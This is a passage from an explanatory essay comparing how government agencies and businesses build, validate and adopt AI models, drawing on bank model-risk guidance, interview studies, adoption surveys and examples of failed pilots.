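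The duty to serve everyone also makes the engineering harder. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, an interview study by Hopkins and Booth (2021), describes a shopping company that recommended products mainly from a small set of familiar brands because other brands' records were messy and expensive to clean. An agency can't drop claimants with messy records, who are often people who have held several short jobs and moved frequently.

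Some organisations outside government also have a duty to serve everyone. Nearly all American hospitals with emergency departments must examine anyone who comes in and stabilise them in an emergency, whether or not they can pay. Electricity companies usually have to supply every household in their area. A hospital that uses a model to decide who is seen first has many of the same problems as a government agency, including patients who can't choose between hospitals.

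Compulsion and the need for legal authority are therefore the clearest differences in kind between government and commercial deployment. They explain why the benefits agency needs so many approvals to train on tax data, but not why Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged too many applications. A bank would have had the same result if it had trained a model on past investigations and set the threshold too low.

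### How banks control their models

Banks are a useful comparison because they also need approval before relying on a model. The main American guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators. It replaced a 2011 letter, so large banks have worked under such guidance for 15 years. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

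Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before using it. Validators examine the model's design and data and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The bank continues to monitor the model after validation and keeps an inventory of its models.

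A bank's model validation is supposed to include "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. Banks should also validate models they buy, although the supplier may withhold the code, data or method. Several of OMB's practices for high-impact AI resemble banks' model-risk practices.

Bank rules on model risk and government rules on AI have different purposes. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a fraud model freezes honest customers' accounts, that definition fits the bank's losses better than a customer's missed rent. Most of a bank's duties to its customers come from other laws, such as those on consumer credit and discrimination. OMB, by contrast, classifies AI as high-impact based on its effect on people's rights and safety.

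The bank guidance is also weaker than it may sound, because it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing fast. Like OMB's memorandum, it also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it probably would not cover a bank system like MiDAS.

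Many governments require less of their own models than American regulators recommend to large banks. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 14 of 36 member countries require a risk assessment before a government body deploys AI, and 11 carry out audits afterwards. The United States and Germany did not take part in the survey. Heavy approval procedures are evidently not universal in government. Security reviews such as FedRAMP make American agencies look more unusual than they are in how they test the model itself.

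### Small companies with similar problems

Most research on how people build machine-learning systems draws on large technology companies and universities. Hopkins and Booth tried to correct this by conducting 17 interviews elsewhere. Twelve of the participants worked at start-ups, and one worked in a city government's analytics office.

Many of these companies' difficulties would be familiar to a benefits agency. A pet-care start-up retrained its model whenever it collected more videos of dogs, and performance sometimes fell unpredictably. Large technology companies often train a model several times on the same data and keep the best version, but the start-up couldn't afford to. It could store its old models and datasets only because Google had given it free cloud credits. Nearly every company struggled to collect enough of the right data and to enter it consistently.

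Control over suppliers was also a problem for one property company. It stopped using proprietary models because its staff could not inspect them when something went wrong, and undocumented changes to suppliers' interfaces often introduced errors into its data. Teams shared what they knew about data and models mainly in conversation, which makes the mismatches that SEI found more likely.

Companies had more freedom than government agencies in two respects. The shopping companies could run A/B tests, in which they gave users different versions of a product and compared the results. Most participants who discussed privacy law said it had made no substantial difference to their work, whereas it can end a project at a US agency that wants another agency's tax records. One well-funded company had spent more than six months of engineering time complying with the GDPR, but found that the effort improved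 its handling of data.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It predates the chatbots that let a small firm use a powerful model without training one. It included no bank or hospital, and only one public employee, which is too few to represent government. It is still good evidence that many obstacles arise without any government involvement, especially where money and expertise are short.

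Later surveys support the view that size matters. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 54% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI across the organisation, compared with a third of those from smaller ones. Within the US government, Brookings found that large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses each in 2025, midsize agencies 48 and small ones five.

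Big agencies more often lack people who can build the software than money. A shortage of money better explains the trouble a small town has than the trouble Veterans Affairs has, since Veterans Affairs is larger than nearly any company. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a five-country survey in which public-sector respondents were a third more likely than average to report a skills gap. In the McKinsey survey, 36% of respondents from financial institutions said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the software itself with AI coding tools. The figure was 17% in the public and social sector, though only 71 people from that sector answered.

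### Surveys of AI use

If government faced far greater obstacles than companies do, one might expect its staff to use AI much less. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports a Gallup poll that asked American employees in the public and private sectors the same questions at the end of 2025.

| Gallup poll, last quarter of 2025 | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
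| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

The near-tie makes government's adoption of AI look stronger than it is, because a larger share of its employees work in offices, where AI is most useful. Frequent use was 40% in finance and 19% in retail, so by this measure government is much closer to retail than to finance. By the second quarter of 2026, 52% of all American workers used AI in their jobs, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), but that figure combines all sectors.

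An employee can also start drafting emails with a chatbot right away, without the matching agreement or new data feed that a fraud model may need. The poll therefore provides little evidence about the obstacles that stop larger systems.

Comparisons between surveys are even less reliable. Allen (2026) compared three American surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) recalculated the results of one of them, the Census Bureau's. The figures below are from around the end of 2025.

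| What the survey counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same survey, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Share of the workforce at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% |

Gallup's 43% of public employees and the 18% of firms do not show that government is far ahead, because the first figure counts people and the second counts firms. Allen thinks this kind of difference is the main reason for the gaps between surveys, since most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. But weighting firms by employees raises the Census Bureau's figure by only 14 points, which leaves 46 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest results unexplained. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents probably matter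 a great deal too.

The wording of a survey question can sharply change how much AI use firms report. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Reported use in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that by May 2026, under the new question, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms and about 14% of retail firms said they used AI.

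European figures are also hard to combine. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år* reported that 70% of Norwegian state bodies used AI in 2025, up from 34% in autumn 2023. Digital Watch's *AI use grows among EU enterprises in 2025* put the share at one in five for EU firms with at least ten employees. But a ministry with 800 staff counts as a user if a few of them have the software, and a firm of 12 has far fewer people who might have it. Statistics Sweden's *Artificiell intelligens i Sverige* (2026) gives 35% for Swedish firms, but the official statistics don't cover the public sector. They also leave out finance until the 2026 figures, so they can't yet be used to compare a Swedish agency with a Swedish bank.

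Polls of public servants also disagree. The think tank ITIF (2026) reported that more than 70% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries use AI, well above Gallup's American figure. The two polls cover different sets of countries, and Google sponsored ITIF's. Only 18% of ITIF's respondents thought governments were using AI effectively.

### Failed pilots in both sectors

Companies abandon many AI projects too. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe and found that 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. Respondents said their organisations had scrapped an average of 46% of projects between proof of concept and broad adoption. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), only a quarter of respondents said their organisation had moved 40% or more of its AI experiments into production.

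The public-sector figures look similar to S&P Global's, but they measure how far current projects have got, while S&P Global asked how many projects had been abandoned. According to the OECD, 58% of the nearly 1,500 government uses in an EU collection were in planning, development or pilots. Nearly 60% of the uses in the American inventory are at those stages.

Suppose an agency starts 100 projects in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the third. Each takes a year to develop, and none fails. At the end of the third year, the agency has 400 projects in development and 300 in use, so 57% are unfinished. Over the same period, a company that starts 100 projects a year and abandons half of them after a year ends up with 100 in development and 100 in use, so 50% are unfinished. The company has a smaller share of unfinished projects even though it has abandoned 100.

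The share of retired projects is no better a substitute, because a retired tool may have worked well for years. Even two lists of government projects can differ because of how researchers compiled them. A Latin American database shows 70% of uses in operation, probably because it relies on public information, which seldom covers plans and pilots.

A 2024 Deloitte survey in 14 countries, cited by the OECD, is the nearest thing to a shared measure for business and government. Many respondents in both had moved fewer than a third of their generative AI experiments into full production. This suggests that stalled pilots are a general problem, but it can't show whether the problem is somewhat worse in government.

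S&P Global also found that companies with fewer failures were more likely to consider compliance, risk and data availability when choosing projects. These companies may simply be better managed. Still, an agency that has to settle its legal authority before building anything may avoid some of the waste that companies discover later.

### Where government has the advantage

A government can see patterns that no single company can. Suppose a fraud ring files 50 applications with the same phone number. If it spreads them evenly across 25 banks, each bank sees two, which could easily come from a married couple. If it sends them to a national benefits agency instead, the agency sees all 50. Tax authorities also receive wage reports on nearly every employee, including people who have never claimed a benefit, so a model can learn what ordinary earnings look like.

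Some countries make government records easy to link. Denmark has given residents a personal number since 1968, and public bodies use it across their registers. A Danish agency can match people far more reliably than one that has to compare names, though it still needs legal permission to join the files.

Brazil's Alice system, which checks public procurement for signs of fraud, error and waste, shows what broad coverage can do where the records concern purchases and the government already has the right to examine them. According to the OECD, it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth €4.15 billion, and the time to process an audit fell from 400 days to eight. That is about one audit for every 940 purchases, with contracts averaging roughly €20 million per audit, so auditors could concentrate on large contracts. The number of audits doesn't measure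 how much fraud they found.

Long records help agencies test models. Social Security's earnings records go back to 1937, while an online retailer founded in 2015 has never traded through an ordinary recession. An agency with old claims could train a model on cases from before 2008 and test it on cases from 2009 to see how well it performs when many people lose their jobs at once. The bank guidance recommends the same kind of test, on data from a different period. The test works only if the agency kept the original records and can allow for changes in the law. Many agencies have overwritten their original records.

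Government agencies can also buy AI together. A central body can negotiate one price and one set of data protections for hundreds of offices, as GSA does, and agencies can reuse a security assessment. The OECD found that 21 of 36 countries give central support for buying AI. Lower prices are the easiest benefit to obtain. It is harder to tell whether shared purchasing also gets agencies better models, because only 10 of the 36 countries measure the effects of their AI uses.

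Government agencies don't compete with each other. A bank has good reason to hide from its rivals how it catches fraud, but all fifty American states run unemployment insurance under broadly similar federal rules, and one state could share its test cases, failed designs and supplier contract terms with another. Public bodies may also be better at writing such things down. In Hopkins and Booth's study, only the city analytics office described a deliberate effort to document what its staff had learned about their data, and the researchers suspected this was because it was part of a government.
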